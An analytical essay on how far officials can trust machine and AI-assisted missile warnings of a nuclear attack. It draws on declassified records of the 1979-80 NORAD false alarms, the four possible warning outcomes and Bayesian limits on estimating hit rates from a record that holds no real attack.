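# Calibrating trust in machine warnings of nuclear attack that have never faced a real one

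## How a missile warning is assessed, and what calibrated trust means

Missile early warning uses satellites and radar to watch for rocket launches, so that a government learns of a nuclear attack before the warheads land. When sensors and software detect something in flight, a person or a machine must judge whether the data show a real attack. This judgment is called the warning assessment.

No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles; the two bombs of 1945 were dropped from aircraft. Every missile warning so far has concerned a test, a space launch, a conventional missile, an exercise or a fault. People usually learn how far to trust a machine by watching it be right and wrong, but nobody has seen the US warning system handle the nuclear missile attack it was built to detect. The United States is now adding artificial intelligence to that system.

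### One warning, from satellite to president

In September 2011, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, issued an instruction that is a good public guide to the American missile warning system. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) analyzes it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Newer orders may have replaced the instruction and much of the equipment has changed, but Hayes thinks the main design still holds.

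A missile warning starts when a satellite in high orbit detects the infrared light from a large rocket's exhaust, usually within a minute or so of launch. The United States relies mainly on the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) for this. The older Defense Support Program, which launched its first satellite in 1970, ended in September 2026 when the Space Force retired the last two, according to Albon (2026), *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. Those satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Because an infrared sensor registers only heat, crews and computers at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado must interpret whether it comes from a missile. They then send event reports onward. When two satellites detect the same plume from different angles, the software can locate it in three dimensions.

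Radar comes second. A U.S. Air Force description of the unit that runs the warning sensors lists seven ground-based radars, and Hayes names sites in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England. A radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, about ten minutes after launch for an intercontinental missile. The radar then measures the object's path, which software can use to estimate where it will land.

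Dual phenomenology is the American practice of seeking confirmation from both infrared sensors and radar. Because they detect different physical signals, a single cause is unlikely to produce a false warning from both. Sunlight glinting off cloud returns no radar echo, for example, and a radar fault produces no heat for the infrared sensors to detect. STRATCOM rates each kind of sensor green when it covers at least 75 per cent of a defined threat area, yellow when it covers at least 25 but less than 75 per cent, and red below 25 per cent.

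The sensor reports go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attack on North America. Its staff match the reports with each other, work out the characteristics of the apparent attack and join conference calls with other command posts. NORAD's commander makes the assessment for North America, and STRATCOM's commander takes over if the responsible command cannot make it. The assessment goes to the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Canadian government, among others.

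How long each step may take is harder to establish. Hayes quotes a reviewer who speaks only of "minutes and tens of minutes", and STRATCOM redacted its performance measures for theatre warning before releasing the instruction. Unofficial figures usually start from the flight time, which is about thirty minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile and perhaps half that or less for one fired from a submarine near the coast. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, said warning crews had about three minutes after sensor data arrived to reach a first verdict. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives 15 to 30 minutes as the traditional decision time in a nuclear crisis in *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر*, an article relaying a New York Times investigation of Chinese military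 research.

If these figures are roughly right, the first verdict on a land-based missile is due several minutes before any radar can see the target, so it rests on infrared data alone. Radar data, the second phenomenon, arrives later, and waiting for it uses up time that the president would otherwise have.

### Three questions in one warning

A warning bundles together three questions. Was something launched? Where is it going? Is it an attack?

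STRATCOM has terms for the first two. In the instruction, detection means picking out an event such as a missile launch from background noise (aurora, solar glare, interference) and known satellites. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction of flight to separate events that threaten American interests from those that do not. A third role, notification, means passing these results to command centres. A missile counts as a threat if it could threaten North America or various other American and allied interests. That definition would cover a deliberate strike, but also a test missile that had gone off course or a missile fired without authority.

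A launch can pass both technical stages and still leave the last question open. The sensors provide some of the evidence for answering it, since three hundred missiles are more likely to be an attack than one. Other evidence comes from the state of relations between the countries, what intelligence agencies have seen in the preceding days, and whether the supposed attacker had any reason to start a war at that time. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) also argues that AI may be effective at detecting launches but may lack the understanding of political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat. Dual phenomenology does not help much with this judgment either, because even perfect agreement between two sensors about a missile's path gives no direct evidence of why it was fired.

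The distinction matters for trust because the three questions have very different histories. Crews at Buckley handle between six and twenty missiles on an uneventful shift, according to a figure Hayes cites, and in recent wars the count has reached hundreds in a day. They get constant practice at the first question and a good deal at the second, but for nuclear missiles the answer to the third has always been no.

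### Where artificial intelligence enters, as of late 2026

Computers have sorted warning data for decades. Machine learning, in which software derives its sorting rules from past examples, is newer. Public evidence of its use ranges from a dated test result to a sentence in a press article about what might be useful.

The best documented project is a filter for false missile tracks. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, describes it for Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm. Operators track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for each real event. The filter classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 per cent without discarding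 any real events. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told C4ISRNET that the filter is needed because sensors produce more false tracks as they grow more sensitive.

If the 6,500 monthly events include false ones, a ratio of 1,200 false tracks to one real event leaves about five real missiles a month. By Hayes's figure, Buckley's crews see more than that in a quiet shift, so the two counts presumably measure different things. Sodders also does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, so the claim that the filter lost nothing real could rest on a large sample or a rather small one. An 80 per cent cut, if accurate, would still leave about 240 false tracks for every real event.

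It is unclear whether the filter is in service. Space Systems Command expected to accept it for operations by early 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also said operational use would start in 2025. No public confirmation seems to have followed, and in November 2026 Agahi still wrote of the filter's success as a hope.

The Space Force has certainly fielded new ground software. Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted the data-processing part of FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) on 23 September 2025, but did not mention AI. That squadron mostly does theatre warning, which protects troops in a region. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron runs the round-the-clock mission that the Space Force describes as "no-fail", and FORGE should support that mission by early 2027, according to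 Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. FORGE's managers also want it to match satellite detections with ground-radar data. That would speed up the comparison on which dual phenomenology depends, but it would also run both streams through the same software. Two independent sensors protect against a fault in either sensor, but not against a fault downstream of both, where the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose.

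Tools that advise warning operators are a step further from use. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, which describes the Space Force's framework for AI, says specialised tools "could include" an application that helps a missile-warning unit instantly determine what type of missile it is tracking. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026), a trade-press summary, dropped the "could", so someone who read only the summary might suppose that such a tool exists, which the original does not show.

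Then there is a request to industry. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. According to Military Times, it would fuse radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, display results within five seconds of the data's arrival (preferably two), and issue "actionable, confidence-scored alerts". The alerts could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automatic process, or straight into an automated workflow. Proposals were due on 24 September. The published account concerns space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning, so a link to NORAD's assessment would be speculation. The request does show what the Pentagon would like to buy, though: a machine that takes in intelligence reports along with sensor data,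 and so edges from the first two questions towards the third, and that puts a number on its answer. (What such a number can mean when no real attack lies behind it is a separate problem.)

Nobody outside government can say whether the output of any machine-learning model already reaches the NORAD commander during an assessment, or the president after it. Al Bayan reports that Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, said no state has handed the launch button to AI, but AI systems now shape the information and analysis behind a launch decision. He may well be right, but this is an expert's general judgment, with no specific system or date identified.

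### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

The standard account of how far people should trust automation comes from two engineers, John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004). *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) summarises their account as saying that trust is calibrated when a user's confidence in a system matches what the system can and cannot do. Overtrust is confidence that the system does not merit, and undertrust is the rejection of a reliable system. Trust here is the user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the machine.

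Lee and See also asked how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability, and whether the person trusts a particular component or the whole machine. An officer might reasonably trust a warning system to report a launch, trust it less to identify the missile, and hardly trust it at all on the launching country's intentions, so trusting it equally on all three would be a mistake for at least one.

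The word "calibrated" can describe a machine as well as a user's trust in it. A machine's stated probabilities are calibrated if, of the cases it rates at 80 per cent, about 80 per cent prove true. This depends only on the machine's record, so it can hold even if every user ignores the probabilities or treats 80 per cent as certainty. A user can also have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated machine, for example by noticing that it is right only 60 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 90 per cent, and discounting its figures accordingly. To notice this, the user needs a run of cases with known answers.

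### Four outcomes, two of them without examples

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the machine reports an attack and whether one is under way.

| | An attack is under way | No attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine reports an attack** | Hit: no nuclear missile attack on record | False alarm: several on record |
| **The machine reports no attack** | Miss: no nuclear missile attack on record | Correct silence: nearly the whole record |

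The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the machine would report, or hits divided by hits plus misses. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so the hit rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The false-alarm rate is calculated from periods without an attack, for which there are decades of data.

STRATCOM has names for two of these cells, at least in theatre warning. A false report is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release. A mission failure is an event that met the criteria but that the operator did not release. These terms apply to missile events, which are common, so the American system has examples in all four cells when the question is whether something was launched, and its managers can work out how well it performs. If the question is whether a nuclear attack is under way, the column for real attacks is empty.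 Readers can easily mistake a statistic from the first table for one from the second. The 80 per cent figure for the false-track filter comes from the first.

The two columns are also linked, because any detector has a threshold. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms. According to the instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but not brought to zero. STRATCOM chose different settings for different missions. Theatre commanders, facing short flight times, accept more false reports in return for speed, under a doctrine called "assured" warning, whereas strategic warning has to be "unambiguous". Hayes finds the constant demand for unambiguous information unrealistic, even delusional, because real information normally arrives degraded. In peacetime a theatre operator must also take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis the site commander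 may cut that to one. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime therefore describes a somewhat different procedure from the one that may apply in a crisis.

Users see the machine's report, not the state of the world, so they know only which row of the table they are in. In the early 2000s, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses, one for each row. Compliance is acting on the machine's warning. Trust in silence, which Meyer called "reliance", is assuming that all is well when there is no warning. A person can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, an officer who has sat through many false alarms may doubt the next alarm but still feel perfectly safe when the screen is empty.

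The new tools depend on these two responses differently. A confidence-scored alert relies on compliance, while the false-track filter relies on operators' trust when no warning appears, because it removes tracks from their view. If it ever discarded a real missile, operators would see nothing to make them suspicious, and they would not learn of the mistake unless another sensor caught the event or somebody went back through the logs.

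### The missing feedback

Measuring whether trust is calibrated requires a way to know which outputs were right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to the whole approach of trust calibration because of this requirement. They argue that it presupposes an oracle that can judge correctness, a stable standard, and a fixed set of options. In their view, it suits what decision theorists call small worlds, where all the possible states and consequences are known, but researchers have also applied it to large worlds, where they are not.

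Missile warning has features of both a small world and a large one. The world is unusually small in that warheads are either coming or not, and everyone will know which within about half an hour. Every alarm so far has proved false. But an attack might also involve a country, weapon or plan that nobody had listed, which makes the world large.

Psychologists have studied the same difficulty in human experts. Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, known for studying firefighters and other experts who decide fast and well, set out to find where their views conflicted and found that they largely agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they gave two conditions for trusting a skilled person's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback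 on their judgments. They added that feeling confident is not a sign that either condition holds.

Launch detection meets both conditions, because rocket plumes and ballistic paths obey physics and crews soon find out whether a track was real. The judgment that a nuclear attack has begun might meet the first condition, though this is doubtful. A large salvo would follow the same physics, but the political signs around it might be unlike anything on file. This judgment does not meet the second condition, because nobody has had feedback on how they judged a real attack. No officer has ever correctly identified one or mistakenly dismissed one, and neither has any machine trained or tested on those officers' records.

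## What six decades of missile warning have and have not tested

Those officers still left a long record. It goes back at least to October 1960, when an early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Since then the American system has tracked thousands of real launches and raised a number of false alarms. Each event exercised only some parts of the system. The documents are unusually good for 1979 and 1980, when a run of false alarms led Congress and the Pentagon to investigate.

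### Eighteen months of conference calls

In June 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two members, Hart and Goldwater, to look into the latest alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of conference call. A missile display conference links the duty officers at NORAD, the Pentagon's command center, a backup center in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts precautions to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference includes the president.

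| | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row holds for the years before 1979 as well, since the senators write that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

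Every routine conference followed either a real physical signal, such as heat that resembled a rocket plume, or a change in a sensor's position or settings. Harmless foreign launches set off the same procedure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to nearly twelve a day in the first half of 1980, an increase the senators do not explain.

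The count leaves out faults inside the system. A computer or communications device can produce false data without any outside trigger, and NORAD spokesmen told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of such faults before one caused the alarms of June 1980, so the only figure for how often they had occurred earlier is an estimate from memory.

Other accounts give slightly different totals. Phillips's 1981 article in the Harvard Crimson, *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, gives 148 possible threats and five threat assessment conferences, the fifth on 6 June 1980. The 148 looks like a mistake, because the senators' figures for the two periods add up to 147. The fifth conference is harder to dismiss, because *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, also lists it. Four is still the better figure, because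 *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, records that the alarm stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter, also mentions only a display conference for 6 June.

On these numbers, about one display conference in a thousand led to a threat assessment. The officers on duty got daily practice at deciding that North America was not under attack.

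### 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Maryland backup centre showed a massive Soviet missile attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the officers took it seriously because it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and because more than one command post was displaying it, so it did not look like a local glitch.

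The missiles came from a test. The U.S. Space Force says staff at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters, had planned to test new warning and attack-assessment software by simulating a third world war on an off-line backup system. Somehow the simulated launches reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But after a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

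The most detailed account of the next few minutes is a memorandum from Brown to Carter, attached to William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Odom was military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the attack as false and began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon command center called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

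Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Phillips wrote that the alarm reached the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Kimball (2019) wrote that bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown wrote his memorandum much closer to the event and for the president, though he also had an interest in making the episode look contained.

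NORAD's display falsely showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars that should have been tracking them detected none, and the infrared satellites had registered no launches. Both systems were working normally. Some of this sensor data reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's computers, so officers there could compare it with NORAD's version. They found discrepancies in less than a minute, and NORAD's staff began to notice them at about the same time.

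It is less clear when NORAD formally ruled out an attack. Brown says the conference conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a short entry on an Air Force history site, says that the test data ran for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD said it was confident no attack was under way. In December 1979 NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset, a more favorable account than Brown's. These accounts can just about be reconciled if NORAD suspected a false warning within about a minute, the conference reached its verdict before six minutes had passed, and NORAD made its formal statement at eight.

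The headline of a later National Security Archive posting contradicts them, stating that eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway". This is probably wrong, because under a White House notification table of February 1977, a medium or high assessment from NORAD would have turned the call into a missile attack conference at once, and no such conference took place. The Air Force entry gives the same eight minutes but the opposite conclusion, so perhaps a "no" was left out of the headline, but that is a guess.

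Brown assured Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had made a recurrence impossible. But test data passed as real again on 5 March 1980 and the next day, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In the first case, a computer at a new radar site identified a simulated target as a real one. In the second, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position after a mistaken instruction from Buckley. The test teams recognised both errors quickly, but they were expecting simulated missiles and would naturally be quick to suspect that a missile was simulated. Generals were monitoring both tests, and NORAD had briefed everyone involved in the second one three days ahead.

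### 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD checked that its lines were open by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a faulty chip in a communications device began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

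At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, to 200 according to Brown. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because bombers have only minutes to escape a real attack. SAC's screen cleared, then showed missiles again, 2,020 of them. Twelve minutes into the alarm the Pentagon's display, until then blank, showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

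By then, according to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts were convinced the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff whenever such a conference met, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

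The officers had several reasons to disbelieve the screens. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not rise as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's display never showed the false missiles, because its data arrived by another route.

Officials further up the chain learned later that the alarm was false. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places this in November 1979. Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski believed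 an attack was under way for some minutes after the duty officers had stopped believing it, if they ever had.

On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the Maryland center's showed 2,020. A program engineers had installed to catch the error did not identify it in time. SAC's crews started their engines again, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. Investigators settled on the chip as the cause, although Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

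Officers needed different skills in the two episodes. The June data were random, so an officer who knew roughly what an attack should look like could doubt them from the screen alone. The November data came from a scenario written to resemble an attack, so officers could expose them only by checking them against the sensors.

### Real objects and real missiles

The other two threat assessment conferences concerned real objects in the sky. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, tracked a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile, with a predicted point of impact. Odom took the call at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that it was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

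On 15 March 1980 (still the evening of the 14th in Washington), Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, near Japan, during a training exercise. Hart and Goldwater count four missiles. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, written the next day, mentions two. Early in a flight, software can only estimate the area where a missile might land, called the threat fan, and for one of these missiles the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes because tracking had shown that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it.

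Of all the events of those two years, this one exercised the most parts of the system at once. Real missiles were in flight, no equipment had failed, and for a few minutes the data left it unclear where one missile was going. A few more minutes of tracking resolved the ambiguity. If the fan had narrowed onto Oregon, the officers would have had to judge whether the Soviet Union had started a war with a single missile or a training shot had gone badly wrong.

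Since then the sensors have detected missiles fired in real attacks. In the Gulf War of 1991 the satellites detected Iraqi Scuds in flight, and the system passed warnings to Patriot air-defence batteries in Israel and Saudi Arabia. In January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it fired many more in the wars of 2025 and 2026. Regional warning therefore has a record of reporting real attacks as attacks, which nuclear warning has never had.

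But they tested the judgment only lightly. In 2020 Iran had publicly promised revenge for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani a few days earlier, and in 1991, 2025 and 2026 a war was already going on, so nobody had to work out from a plume whether hostilities had begun. An infrared sensor could not have distinguished a nuclear warhead from a conventional one, but officers did not have to worry much about that because neither Iraq nor Iran was known to have nuclear warheads.

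### Which parts each event tested

| Event | Sensors | Computers | Communications | Judgment that an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Tracked a falling rocket body | Reported it as a missile launch | Passed on the false report | Officers rejected a false attack |
| Exercise data, November 1979 | Worked, and exposed the error | Displayed simulated launches as real | Passed on the false data | Officers rejected a false attack |
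| Soviet training, March 1980 | Detected real missiles | At first gave a possible impact area that included North America | Worked | Tracking settled the matter in five minutes |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Worked, and exposed the error | Worked at NORAD | Created the false data | Officers rejected a false attack |
| Scuds, 1991 | Detected real attacks | Tested on regional warning | Carried warnings to Patriot batteries | Easy, with a war in progress |
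| Iranian missiles, 2020, 2025 and 2026 | Detected real attacks | Tested on regional warning | Tested on regional warning | Easy, after open threats or in wartime |

The sensors have by far the best record, because every launch tests them, whatever its purpose. The computers and the communications have each failed. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers recovered from these failures because the sensors were working and the officers could check them separately. Sensors can also fail: in 1983, Soviet satellites reported American missiles that did not exist. None of the American cases shows what happens when the sensors and the computers fail at the same time.

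In every case in the last column, the officers only had to reject the warning of a nuclear attack or wait for it to clear. In November and June, they rejected it after noticing that the screens showed missiles that the sensors had not detected. In a real attack, the screens and sensors would agree, and the officers would have to conclude from this within a few minutes that the attack was real, even though most of their experience would lead them to expect a false alarm.

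### A real attack behind a false one

Brown told Carter that the false alarm of November 1979 had provided "considerable reassurance" about the warning system, since redundant data had allowed people to override a computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater came to much the same view of the June 1980 alarms, concluding that people had caught the machinery's errors and that the United States had at no point been close to nuclear war. But Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

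In the June alarms, the command posts recognised the false data quickly, but afterwards there was "an air of confusion" while officers hunted for its source. If a real attack had begun in those minutes, officers who had just established that the missiles on the screen were false would have had to notice that some of them were now real. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have coped, which neither alarm could settle. The senators also asked, again without offering an answer, whether the crews' training struck the right balance between following checklists and using judgment, given that nobody can write a checklist for every scenario.

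The alarm of 3 June lasted 32 minutes and an intercontinental missile takes about 30 to reach its target, so an entire attack could have started and finished during the alarm. The direct feeds from the satellites were unaffected and would presumably have registered the launches. But people looking for the cause of a malfunction may well mistake a new alarming signal for another symptom of it.

The National Security Archive summarises a concern raised by Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during one of the false alarms, or if relations had been very tense, American officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers, or done something worse. The errors were exposed because no sensor report matched the warning on the screen, and a harmless launch would have supplied one that seemed to match. The Kuril launches and the first June alarm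 were less than three months apart, so it is easy to imagine them happening on the same night.

### Why new software restarts the record

Most of the machines that produced this evidence are gone. NORAD's computers in 1979 and 1980 were part of a system called 427M. GAO counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in it. Hart and Goldwater write that the Air Force conceived the system in 1968 and brought it on line in 1979. GAO did not expect it to reach its initial operating standard until November 1981, and by then NORAD already planned to replace it by 1988.

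A measured false-alarm rate depends on the program, its thresholds and the sensors that supply its data. When engineers replace the program, the old rate is at best a rough guide to the new one. They can correct every fault found in the old record, and NORAD did much of this in 1980, when it opened a separate $16 million test site, added checks on outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. GAO concluded that alarms like those of November and June should not recur. But Brown had also warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might cause a false alert, and the old code's history doesn't help estimate how many such faults the new code contains.

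Some of the record still applies after a change of software. Rocket plumes obey the same physics, and a sensor that stays in service keeps its history. The officers keep their experience too, but part of it is knowledge of how the old machine went wrong. After June 1980, for example, a duty officer at SAC would have been right to distrust a display that suddenly showed 2,020. Nobody yet knows the typical errors of a new program, and they may look as plausible as the exercise did in November 1979.

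Changing the software can also cause false alarms. The November alarm came from a test of new warning software, and the March 1980 errors occurred while NORAD was testing a new radar site and the 427M system.

FORGE, the new ground software, will reset the system's track record again. If it processes launches badly, Buckley's crews should find out fairly soon, because they see real missiles on every shift. But if it has only two or three internal faults a year, as NORAD's spokesmen guessed the old system did, it will take several years of service to tell whether FORGE is any better in that respect.

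Machine learning could shorten the useful life of such a record further. When developers retrain a model on new data, they change how it distinguishes tracks, so for this purpose it is a new program even if its name and screen stay the same. A team that retrained its model every few months would never run one version long enough to measure how often it produces a rare fault.

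## What can be inferred from a record without attacks

Suppose a team left one version of its warning software running for decades. An officer who received an alarm from it would want to know how likely the attack was to be real. Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability theory, gives that probability if the officer can supply the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

### Bayes' rule for a warning

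Take a period such as a year. Let p be the base rate, the probability that an attack comes in that period before anyone considers a warning. Let H be the hit rate, and F the number of false alarms to expect in a period without an attack. Then

P(attack | alarm) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The left side is the probability of an attack given that an alarm has sounded. On the right, pH is the expected number of true alarms and (1 − p)F the expected number of false ones, so the formula gives true alarms as a share of all alarms. Equivalently, the odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by H/F.

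The false-alarm rate has the most data behind it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the risk that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. It uses American figures for 1977 to 1983, when each year had either no threat assessment conferences or two. There were six in those seven years, a little under one a year. If such alarms come at random, this count is consistent with a true rate between about 0.3 and 1.9 a year. That estimate is imprecise, but far better than any available for the other two terms.

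The rate also depends on what counts as an alarm. Marsh (1985), a US Navy lieutenant, criticised two earlier researchers in the thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* for treating every missile display conference as a false alarm. The number of conferences had been rising, and Marsh attributed this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. None of these would mean that the machinery was getting worse. NORAD has not released false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues, so outsiders know the rate mainly for computers that no longer exist.

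### How far the quiet years go

The evidence for the base rate of nuclear attack is a run of years without one. Statisticians use the rule of three as a shortcut in such cases.

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this limit is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster in the operating theatre, as long as n is above 30.

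The record from the Greenland moon echoes of October 1960 to October 2026 covers 66 years without an attack. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/66, or 4.5 per cent a year, and the exact calculation gives 4.4. Counting days instead of years does not lower the limit, because about 24,000 days without an attack give a daily limit of about 3 in 24,000, which adds up to the same figure over a year. Barrett and colleagues did a similar calculation for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, using the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, and got 8 per cent. They conceded that many readers would find even that too high to be a useful check on their model.

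An upper limit of 4.4 per cent on the yearly probability of attack rules out very few estimates that anyone holds. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 66 years without an attack would be 94 per cent. If it were 1 in 100, the chance would still be 52 per cent. The record is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower probability as under the higher one. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

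Even this modest result assumes that every year carries the same risk, so October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, counts the same as any other October. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, objects to describing the likelihood of nuclear attack as a frequency, because a first attack and the response to it would change the likelihood of a second. The objection is weaker against an upper limit on the likelihood of a first attack, but it is a good reason not to read 4.4 per cent as the rate at which attacks would recur.

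The rule gives no information about the hit rate, because each trial would have to be a real attack and there have been none. With n at zero, (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for any miss rate p, so the record fits every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally well.

### The same alarm in a quiet year and in a crisis

How much this gap matters depends on whether the machine has raised an alarm. We can assume one false alarm a year, close to the rate for 1977 to 1983, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each year. The chance of attack is only an assumption, though it is well within the limit.

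| Situation | Probability of attack beforehand | Hit rate | False alarms | Probability of attack after an alarm | Chance of an attack with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.1% | 50% | 1 a year | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Quiet year | 0.1% | 99% | 1 a year | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crisis week | 10% | 90% | 1 a year | 84% | 1 in 100 |
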